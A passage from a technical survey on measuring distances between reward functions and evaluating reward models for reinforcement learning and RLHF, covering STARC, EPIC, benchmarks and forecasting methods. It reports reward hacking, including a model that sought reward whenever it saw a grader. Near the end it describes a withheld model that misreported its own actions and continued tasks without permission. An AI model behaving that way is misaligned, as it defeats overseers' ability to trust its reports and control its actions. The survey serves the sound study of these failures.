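The guarantee also covers more than many developers need. R₄, which adds a penalty of 10 for moving from state 1 to state 0, has the same best policy as R₁, so an agent trained perfectly on R₄ would lose nothing. But a policy that starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and then leaves state 1 one time in five is worth 1.82 under R₁ and 0 under R₄. Training on R₄ could replace this policy with one that never leaves state 0, which is worth 0 under both. The loss is 91 percent of the difference between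 the best and worst policies under R₁, and the STARC distance is accordingly large, at 0.92 out of 2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The measures combined different ways of canonicalising, normalising and measuring distance. For 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they computed each measure and the regret of optimising one reward when the other was the true reward.

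| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, Euclidean lengths | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

By squared correlation, EPIC accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in regret and the better STARC version for about 76 percent. VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance, and eight of the ten best measures used VAL. The choice of size and distance also mattered. With one poor choice, based only on the largest entries, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052.

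This test used only regret between optimal policies, so it did not examine the stronger guarantee for all pairs of policies. It also put EPIC at a disadvantage by sampling states uniformly, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving out implausible transitions. The other two measures in the top ten used a version of VAL that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. That version did well only with weights that ignore impossible transitions, so much of STARC's advantage may come from ignoring them. The rewards were random, so the experiment doesn't show how the measures compare on rewards learned from people.

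A second experiment used Reacher, where states and actions are continuous and the distance has to be estimated from samples. The researchers compared the true reward with four others, using VAL and Euclidean lengths.

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Second, less valuable target added | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

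The distances are in the order the researchers expected, but their values are misleading. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be 0, and the negative of the true reward should be at distance 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise always adds to the distance because the calculation removes the signs of the errors. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards. It would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to accept any learned reward below a fixed distance, because a perfect reward could be rejected.

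Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the computation VAL requires. VAL needs the value of a policy in every state, which in a large environment means training a neural network to estimate it. They call this somewhat contradictory, because comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid such training. The objection is fair about computing time, but VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which can be random. It doesn't have to find a good policy, so it avoids the rollout method's problem that a policy can fail because training failed.

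### Which environments a guarantee covers

STARC's bounds are tighter than EPIC's because they apply to a particular environment. For example, the two grid rewards have a STARC distance of 0 on the slippery floor and the maximum distance on the dry floor. A developer who measured only on the slippery floor would have no warning that the rewards differ on the dry floor.

Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, and reinforcement learning requires those anyway. They recommend using the transitions of another environment to find out how a learned reward will do there. This answers the objection if the developer knows where the system will operate and can sample from that environment. That may be realistic for a robot in a factory, but it often isn't for an agent that will face unfamiliar situations.

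One argument for EPIC is that an impossible transition may become possible. Suppose a fault in deployment swaps the effects of the two actions whenever the agent is in state 0. Every step from state 0 then earns a reward of 10 under R₅, so an agent trained on R₅ would stay there, while one trained on R₁ would still go to state 1. The EPIC distance of 0.69 between R₁ and R₅ reflects a real disagreement in this new environment, although it looked like an error in the original one.

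However, R₅ and R₆ show that, because of EPIC's breadth, agreement on many impossible transitions can hide complete disagreement on the few that matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that distances like EPIC still limit the loss for any pair of policies, with a single constant for every environment. The limit is proportional to the overall size of the reward, so it can be far larger than the greatest possible loss in a given environment.

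The two kinds of distance therefore measure different things, and a developer can compute both. Computing the STARC distance in several plausible deployment environments and taking the largest value would also detect the disagreement between the grid rewards, provided that one of those environments has a dry floor.

### Comparing rewards with missing data

DARD reduces the number of transitions needed for a comparison, but a data set may still lack some of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues give an example with eight states and one action, in which every reward is the same constant plus random shaping, so the canonical reward for a given transition should never vary. Across 1,000 random shapings, EPIC's canonical reward had a standard deviation of 0 with all transitions recorded, 2.84 with a third missing, and 7.36 with 77 percent missing. DARD's canonical reward varied less.

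Their own method, the sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD), averages over next states that follow from the recorded transitions. Let S₁ be the states that follow s′, S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the starting states in the data and S₄ the states that follow them. Using these in a formula like EPIC's gives

R(s,a,s′) + γE[R(s′,A,S₁)] − E[R(s,A,S₂)] − γE[R(S₃,A,S₄)].

Because these groups of states differ, shaping no longer cancels. SRRD therefore adds four more terms, where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂:

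γ²E[R(S₁,A,S₅)] − γE[R(S₂,A,S₆)] + γE[R(S₃,A,S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄,A,S₅)].

The potentials of S₁ to S₄ left over from the first line now cancel against those in the second, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel within the second line.

Only the last two terms pair states that need not follow one another. Some of the transitions these terms require usually exist, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃ (apart from states where a run ends). The theoretical argument for SRRD's robustness assumes that few of the other transitions are missing, which may not be true of a small data set.

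SRRD has an upper bound on regret, and Nyanhongo and colleagues tested it in settings from grid worlds to StarCraft II and hospital records. It was better than both DARD and EPIC at recognising which agent a reward came from, which is good evidence that it can detect differences in sparse data. But recognising an agent is a different task from predicting how much return an agent would lose by using a learned reward.

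### How wrong assumptions affect inverse reinforcement learning

A reliable distance such as STARC is also useful for theory. It can measure how far a reward learned from demonstrations could be from the true reward if the learner's assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong in a particular way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* takes this approach and finds that very mild errors in the assumptions can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

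The two-state environment shows how a wrong discount factor can do this. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 acts on R₁ with a discount factor of 0.5. Going to state 1 is always worth 1 more than going to state 0, so the demonstrator goes there about 73 percent of the time. A learner who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.6 will find that R₁ fits the data perfectly, since the difference is still 1. But every reward that differs from R₁ by shaping with a factor of 0.6 fits equally well, including this one, which uses a potential of −20 in state 1:

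| Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 20 | 9 |

Suppose an agent optimises this reward with the correct discount factor of 0.5. Staying in state 0 is worth 0, while moving to state 1 and staying there is worth −11 + 0.5 × 18 = −2. The agent therefore stays in state 0, which is the worst it can do under R₁. The learned reward reverses the whole policy ordering, so its STARC distance from R₁ is 2, the maximum.

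A smaller mistake doesn't reduce the worst case. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.6, a potential of −200 produces the same reversal. More demonstrations wouldn't help either, because both rewards fit them perfectly. A learner that prefers small or simple rewards would probably choose R₁, and the error would also be harmless if the agent optimised the learned reward with the learner's discount factor. But the learner couldn't tell from the data alone that its assumption was wrong.

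## Comparing reward models when the true reward is unknown

EPIC, DARD and STARC can measure how far a learned reward is from the true one only if someone has the true reward or a good stand-in for it. A simulator can often supply one. For chat assistants and many robots, the true reward exists only in people's judgements, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as preference benchmarks, disagreement between evaluators, forecasts of what training will do and inspection of the reward model.

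### Which differences matter when each answer gets one score

When each answer gets one score, r(x,y), potential shaping amounts to adding an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt, which leaves the policy ordering unchanged. This remains true with a KL penalty. The best penalised policy is now proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp([r(x,y) + b(x)]/β) = exp(b(x)/β) × π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The factor exp(b(x)/β) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1.

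Multiplying all scores by a positive number c also preserves the ordering if there is no penalty. With a penalty, the objective becomes

E[c r] − β KL = c × {E[r] − (β/c) KL},

so training on c r with penalty β is the same as training on r with penalty β/c. If we multiply the scores by 5 and train with β = 0.5, we get the policy that the original scores would give with β = 0.1, which favours high-scoring answers far more strongly. Two reward models can therefore agree on every ranking, yet one may cause overoptimisation at a penalty that is safe for the other.

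Under a fixed penalty, two reward functions give the same best policy exactly when their difference depends only on the prompt, at least for answers the reference policy can give. This follows from taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores within each prompt, so it allows many more changes.

| Use of the reward model | Changes that make no difference |
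|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Anything that preserves the order of answers to each prompt |
| Training without a penalty | A shift for each prompt, and one positive scale for all prompts |
| Training with a fixed KL penalty | A shift for each prompt |

Leaving the shifts in can make a comparison very misleading. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true rewards of 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard prompt have 1 and 2. A reward model that swaps the scores within each pair gets both choices wrong, but its correlation with the true reward is 0.96, because it still scores both answers to the easy prompt above both answers to the hard one. Once we subtract each prompt's average, the correlation is −1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg that found a milder version of this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where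 people vote on answers from two anonymous models. The overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among four answers to one prompt.

### Distances without a true reward

STARC's canonicalisation also subtracts each prompt's average in this setting. Value-adjusted levelling subtracts the expected return of a fixed policy, which for single-answer tasks is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt. Computing a STARC distance between two reward models would therefore require only a sample of answers and both models' scores for them.

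Even so, no one seems to have published an application of EPIC or STARC to a language model's reward model. The nearest case is probably *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, which compares CLIP's rewards with hand-written ones for known goals.

The likely obstacle is that there is no true reward to compare with. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) criticizes work on reward distances for assuming access to this reward, which may not be available when people's preferences are the only guide. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for data sets that contain true rewards.

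This objection has partial answers. Developers can compare the learned reward with the stand-in already described, though this won't reveal any error the two share. For mathematics or code, an automatic checker can supply part of the true reward. Developers can also measure the distance between two learned rewards. If they are 0.4 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one is 0.2 or more from the true reward. A small distance is much less informative, because both could be wrong in the same way.

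### Preference benchmarks

The most common substitute is *ranking accuracy*, the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model scores the right answer higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that developers use it largely because it needs only preference labels, which people can provide. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public benchmark based on it, with chat, reasoning and safety prompts that each come with one chosen and one rejected answer.

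*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of the original's 50. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models have already trained on them.

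The sixth domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The domain therefore tests both the order of the scores and the size of the differences between them, and that size matters for training with a KL penalty.

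Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RewardBench 2 as one of seven benchmarks for testing reward models that write critiques.

Malik and colleagues also examined whether a high benchmark score predicts good results in use, and found that it did for best-of-n sampling. They had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

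The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same initial policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with a KL penalty. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A low benchmark score gave a rough warning of poor results, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. These policies performed about as well as one trained on the same data with direct preference optimisation, which averaged 60.3.

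Results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

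This experiment provides little evidence about overoptimisation, because the researchers reported the best intermediate version of each policy. If a policy improved and then collapsed, its result would reflect only the improvement.

### Checking a benchmark against human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models by asking people to judge the policies trained with them. They first built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. Researchers can use the second part to test whether the response a reward model scores highest eventually gets worse as it chooses from more responses. On a coding test, this happened with many reward models.

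The researchers then took nine popular reward models and used each to label training data for the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and another became the rejected one. The researchers trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. They put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes, which were used to give each model a score that works like an Elo rating.

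| Reward model used | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 |
| No further training | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
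| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement, including the largest. InternLM2-7B did clearly better than its 20-billion-parameter sibling.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories was slightly more predictive than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

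With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The figure is probably also too high, because the researchers compared many measures and reported the best. Their choice of reward models helps explain the negative result for RewardBench. They picked popular models that did well on it, which left little variation in quality for the benchmark to detect. The researchers also note that direct preference optimisation uses fixed data and may expose fewer errors than PPO, in which the policy keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score.

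### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain one way accuracy can fail to predict the result of training. Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores of likely answers to be far enough apart. They measure this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt.

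The reason is simplest for a policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄],

where r̄ is the average reward of the policy's answers. If we square these slopes and add them up, the total is at most the sum of π(y)[r(y) − r̄]², because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). That sum is the reward variance. The overall slope is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores, and if the policy's likely answers all score about the same, training barely moves.

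Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial slope does not grow quickly. They show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of 10. The result applies to both the true and learned rewards, and to ordinary language models.

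To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward functions, all normalised to the same scale. A published reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They learned some rewards from comparisons of the policy's own answers and others from comparisons of answers in an existing data set. They also made a "flat" reward by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing any ranking.

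| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, data-set answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from data-set answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards. Even the true reward did worse than one of the learned rewards for the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

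The negative correlation is partly a result of the experiment's design, since Razin and colleagues included a perfectly accurate reward that they had deliberately made poor for training. They don't conclude that accuracy is unimportant. With longer training, the gains from a learned reward levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

Reward variance indicates how fast training will change a policy, but not whether the change will increase the true reward. In a second experiment with published reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most but did not give the highest true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all policies.

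*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* concludes more broadly that ranking accuracy and similar measures treat every departure from the true reward as harmful, even though errors affect training differently. For example, a flat reward mostly slows training, while one that overrates a terrible answer can teach the model to give that answer.

### Disagreement among evaluators

Developers with several reward models or AI judges can average their scores and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only for errors that the models or judges don't share.

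Suppose judge j's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error c + u_j, where c is common to all judges and u_j is the judge's own. All these errors are independent, and each u_j has the same variance. With J judges, Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The error that the judges share cancels when we compare their scores, so it doesn't affect disagreement, but averaging the scores doesn't reduce this error.

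| Five judges | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of average's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Separate errors only | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The second panel disagrees ten times as much, yet the variance of its average error is about a fifth as large. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel of any size does better than two independent judges.

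Afrin and Shihab also prove that analyzing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives an extra point for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better and the judges made no mistake, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the panel.

The researchers then consider a developer who picks whichever of K answers has the highest average score. If the errors in the average score have standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most σ√(2 ln K) in expectation, apart from any shift shared by all answers to the prompt. For K = 256, this is 3.3σ. Bakshi and Bose's bound for 256 plans was 16σ because it assumed nothing about the tails. The 3.3σ bound is therefore unsafe to use if a few answers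 have extreme errors, as in the example with one overrated answer among 1,000.

Researchers often use a stronger judge as the outside evidence, but if that judge is wrong about an answer, all the other judges appear to be wrong by the same amount, which looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, and keeping only the errors that appear relative to both. Two closely related language models would not be suitable, because they may make the same mistakes.

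Afrin and Shihab cite two earlier studies that fit this analysis. In a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others, averaging reward models did not remove the errors they shared. In a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, choosing data by how much reward models disagreed did no better than choosing it at random.

### Predicting what training will amplify

A developer may not need the true reward to predict how a policy will change. Suppose a reward changes by a small amount Δr. The best penalised policy then gives each answer about 1 + Δr/β times its old weight. After we make the probabilities add up to 1 again, the average of any feature f of the answers changes by approximately

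Cov(f, Δr)/β,

where the covariance is over the policy's answers to one prompt. For example, suppose half of a policy's answers have headers and a new reward model raises the scores of those answers by 0.3. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts that 65 percent of answers will have headers after training, and the exact figure is 64.6 percent.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to robots in *CRITICHACK*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot's attempts. Sometimes the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The table gives the change in each outcome after training, in percentage points. The starting rates were 17.2 percent for success and 14.1 percent for opening the wrong drawer and failing the task.

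| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Developers would probably miss this problem, because the success rate rises and the reward model looks accurate. The probability that Robometer scores a random success above a random failure is 0.85. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the probability is only 0.54, barely better than chance. The overall figure is still high because only about 17 percent of the failures involve the wrong drawer, and Robometer usually scores the other failures below successes.

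If the change is the whole reward and the feature is whether an outcome occurs, the covariance is the outcome's probability multiplied by the difference between its average score and the overall average. Weak optimisation therefore makes an outcome more common if it scores above average. Most failed attempts get little done and score low, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score above average and become more common, even though Robometer doesn't score wrong-drawer attempts higher than successes.

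Whether training increases an outcome depends on the score of the attempts that the outcome can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube and sometimes stacked a decoy. It chose a cube by position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would reward wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent with training, and in the other two it did not increase. The researchers' predictions from this check were correct in all nine studies where they used it.

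The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials each, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 percent of the time, policies trained with Robometer 24.2 percent, and policies trained on task completion 10.0 percent. The researchers fixed the problem by altering the images before scoring them so that objects not mentioned in the instruction appeared in their original positions, and the robot therefore received no reward for moving the wrong drawer.

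Developers can do this check before training, but they have to know which failure to look for and be able to recognise it in the original policy's attempts. If the original policy never makes a particular mistake, the check gives no information about it. In the PointMaze example, the check would have given no warning if none of the attempts had reached the mirage.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

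Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use the covariance to predict the effect of replacing or modifying a reward model. They score samples from the current policy with the old and new reward models, and Δr is the difference between the scores. The method does not require the true reward. Because training may end before reaching the best penalised policy, they replace 1/β with a coefficient fitted to the results.

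They tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They made eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version left these rewards unchanged for comparison. They trained six copies of the policy on each version for 200 steps, 54 runs in all. They fixed the forecasts in advance. With two of the versions, answers grew until many hit the length limit, so the main analysis excludes those two versions under a rule they had set beforehand.

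The method predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast was consistent across the six policies. It accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the coefficients were fitted to the same runs. In a better test, the researchers kept those coefficients and replaced the reward model with three stronger ones, and the method accounted for 66 percent of the variation.

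The fitted coefficients were between 41 and 49, while 1/β was 200, so the policies moved only about a quarter as far as the formula for the best penalised policy implies. The method also worked with GRPO, a training algorithm that removes differences in scale by dividing scores by their spread within each prompt.

Predicting whether a modification would be harmful was harder. The researchers used the average score of two stronger reward models as a substitute for the true reward, and forecast how much each modification would widen the gap between the original reward model's score and this average. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the modifications forecast to widen the gap least tended to widen it more than the others.

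A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking also reversed. The policy changed most when a modification reduced the reward for headers, which it was already using heavily. The three stronger reward models kept their order throughout, so the forecast may be more reliable for ordinary upgrades than for targeted penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance during training because the policy's incentives change as its answers change.

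### Inspecting the reward model

Developers can also look for errors in the reward model itself, for example by altering a single feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes. Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 answers without changing any other text. Removing headers and bold text lowered the average score by 0.174 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, and removing both lowered it by 0.485. The two separate effects add up to less than half of the combined effect, so testing one feature at a time would have understated how much formatting affected the score.

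Knowing what a reward model favours is not enough to predict what a policy will learn. In the experiment above, a forecast based on these deletions accounted for only 50 percent of the variation, and for 7 percent of the variation in length, compared with 84 percent for the covariance. When a reward model gave more for headers, it also gave more to the longer answers that tended to contain them, and training made answers longer, which deleting the headers doesn't reveal.

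Another approach examines the network's internal representations with a probe, typically a small classifier used to predict some property from them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark of six probing tasks, each covering a different aspect of human preference. The results correlated strongly with language models' performance after alignment training, and they showed that reward models often fail to capture several aspects of preference at once. A second technique identifies which aspects a reward model relies on when it scores a particular answer.

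That second step matters because a network may represent a property without using it to compute the score. Probes also test only for the properties that researchers choose, so a probe for helpfulness would not have revealed that OpenAI's reward model favoured goblins.

### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two learned rewards | That at least one of them is wrong | An error they share, and which of the two is wrong |
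| Preference benchmark | Frequent ranking errors on the benchmark's answers | Rare errors, errors on the trained policy's answers, and most differences in scale |
| Reward variance | That training will be slow | Whether training will improve the true reward |
| Disagreement among evaluators | Errors that only some evaluators make | Errors that all of them make |
| Scores of the original policy's attempts | Known failures that training will make more common | Failures that nobody has labelled or that don't yet occur |
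| Covariance with a change in reward | Which measured features will increase or decrease | Whether the change is good, and later reversals |
| Deletion tests and probes | Whether a chosen feature affects the score or is represented in the network | Features nobody tests, and how a policy will respond |

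## Whether comparison is needed before deployment

Each method for checking a reward misses some harmful errors, so a developer has to decide which checks to require before deployment. The argument for comparing reward functions runs as follows:

1. A learned reward will differ from the intended one.
2. Some differences cause serious loss once a policy optimises the reward.
3. Neither test accuracy nor behaviour in the training environment reliably reveals these differences.
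4. A comparison of reward functions can reveal them earlier or more cheaply.
5. Developers should therefore compare rewards before deployment.

Comparison here means measuring how far a learned reward is from the true reward, or from the best available stand-in, on a chosen set of transitions or answers.

### How well the evidence supports each premise

Few people would dispute premise 1. People make mistakes when they give feedback, and even unlimited data can leave the reward partly undetermined. But many differences are harmless, because equivalent rewards can give very different numbers.

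Premise 2 is also well supported. Almost any learned reward is hackable in the formal sense, a tiny average error can allow large regret, and researchers have repeatedly seen true performance fall as training increased a proxy reward. It is much less clear how often flaws in production reward models cause serious loss; the model that favoured goblins, for example, did little damage.

The evidence for premise 3 is strong on test accuracy. Two judges had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained with one was good and the policy trained with the other collapsed. The evidence on behaviour is from the PointMaze experiment, where the policies that came with two of the learned rewards performed well, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed.

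*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a related failure in TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. One wrong line of code replaced a separate ratio for each token with an average over the whole sequence. The training loss fell normally and the policy seemed to improve, although the gradients were wrong throughout. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. The account comes from a single independent researcher. It shows that training curves can look normal while something is wrong, but comparing rewards would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the algorithm.

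Premise 3 also leaves open whether tests outside the training environment would work, so someone could accept it and conclude that developers should test policies more widely.

Most of the dispute concerns premises 4 and 5. The evidence that comparison reveals harmful differences comes mainly from small simulated environments in which researchers knew the true reward. Even there, EPIC failed to detect the error in the Mirage reward under most coverage distributions. The developer of a chat assistant must first pay for a stand-in for the true reward, and that stand-in may share the learned reward's errors.

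Premise 5 doesn't follow from the other four. It also requires that comparison justify its cost by catching enough errors that other checks miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a company's candidate reward models have a serious flaw, and that testing the trained policies misses a fifth of these, so flaws get through in 2 percent of candidates. If comparison would catch half of them, and each released flaw costs 100 units, it saves an average of 1 unit per candidate. Suppose it costs 0.1 units to run and wrongly delays a fifth of the good candidates at a cost of 2 units each. Its average cost is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.46 units per candidate, so it is worth doing. If it caught only a tenth of the flaws that testing missed, it would save 0.2 units, which is less than it costs.

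The need for comparison therefore depends mainly on how often comparison and policy testing miss the same errors. In PointMaze, EPIC and policy training each caught errors that the other missed, which is a reason to expect only partial overlap. But we can't estimate the size of the overlap for language models from a few rewards in one maze.

### Policies may not pursue their reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that a trained agent tries to get reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning he discusses, reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the resulting policy may pursue something other than reward. Many worst-case results describe the behaviour that would maximise a learned reward. If the policy is pursuing something else, that behaviour may be a poor guide to what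 it will do.

The slope for an answer's logit, π(y)[r(y) − r̄], illustrates his point because it shrinks as the answer's current probability, π(y), falls. In the example with 1,000 equally likely answers, the overrated terrible answer has a slope of about 0.001. If the policy gave that answer only once in a billion samples, the slope would be about a billionth, and training would probably never sample the answer. The policy would then be unlikely to learn to exploit the error in the reward, even though the reward would be just as wrong.

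But reward still shapes what the policy learns. When all 1,000 answers are equally likely, the terrible answer's slope is about twice the excellent answer's, and it grows as the terrible answer becomes more common. The CoastRunners boat didn't need to seek points to end up circling. A policy may also find errors in the reward deliberately, as in Anthropic's experiment with exploitable environments, where training produced a model that sought reward whenever it could see a grader. Turner's objection doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling or a planner that ranks its plans by learned reward, because these methods select directly for that reward.

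Turner's argument implies that a developer comparing rewards should pay more attention to errors on answers that training could plausibly reach than to equally large errors on answers it couldn't. Comparison can't rule out a policy that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, so developers also need other checks before deployment.

### Distances that reject usable rewards

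A reward can be far from the true one and still train a good policy. R₄ has the same best policy as R₁ despite the large STARC distance between them, and the directly fitted reward in Bouncing Balls trained good policies despite a large EPIC distance. A fixed distance cutoff could therefore rule out both rewards.

Defenders of comparison can reply that a large STARC distance proves that some change of policy would raise or maintain the learned return while losing a substantial share of the true return. The developer should then find the transitions responsible. For R₄ there is only one, the transition out of state 1, which carries a penalty of 10. A designer who never wants the agent to leave that state could reasonably accept the penalty.

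This reply is convincing, but it weakens premise 5. If developers have to investigate a large distance before they know whether it matters, the comparison can help them find errors but can't serve as a pass-or-fail test. Investigation also takes expert time, in addition to the computation that EPIC and STARC require.

### Testing the policy directly

Skalse and colleagues, who proved that most learned rewards are hackable, recommend training a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. This checks how the system behaves, which is what matters in the end. It can also reveal faults unrelated to the reward function, such as a broken training task.

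In September 2026, for example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need to know whether or where the training reward had gone wrong to find these problems. But it found them only after training the model, and a check that finds a fault earlier could save that expense.

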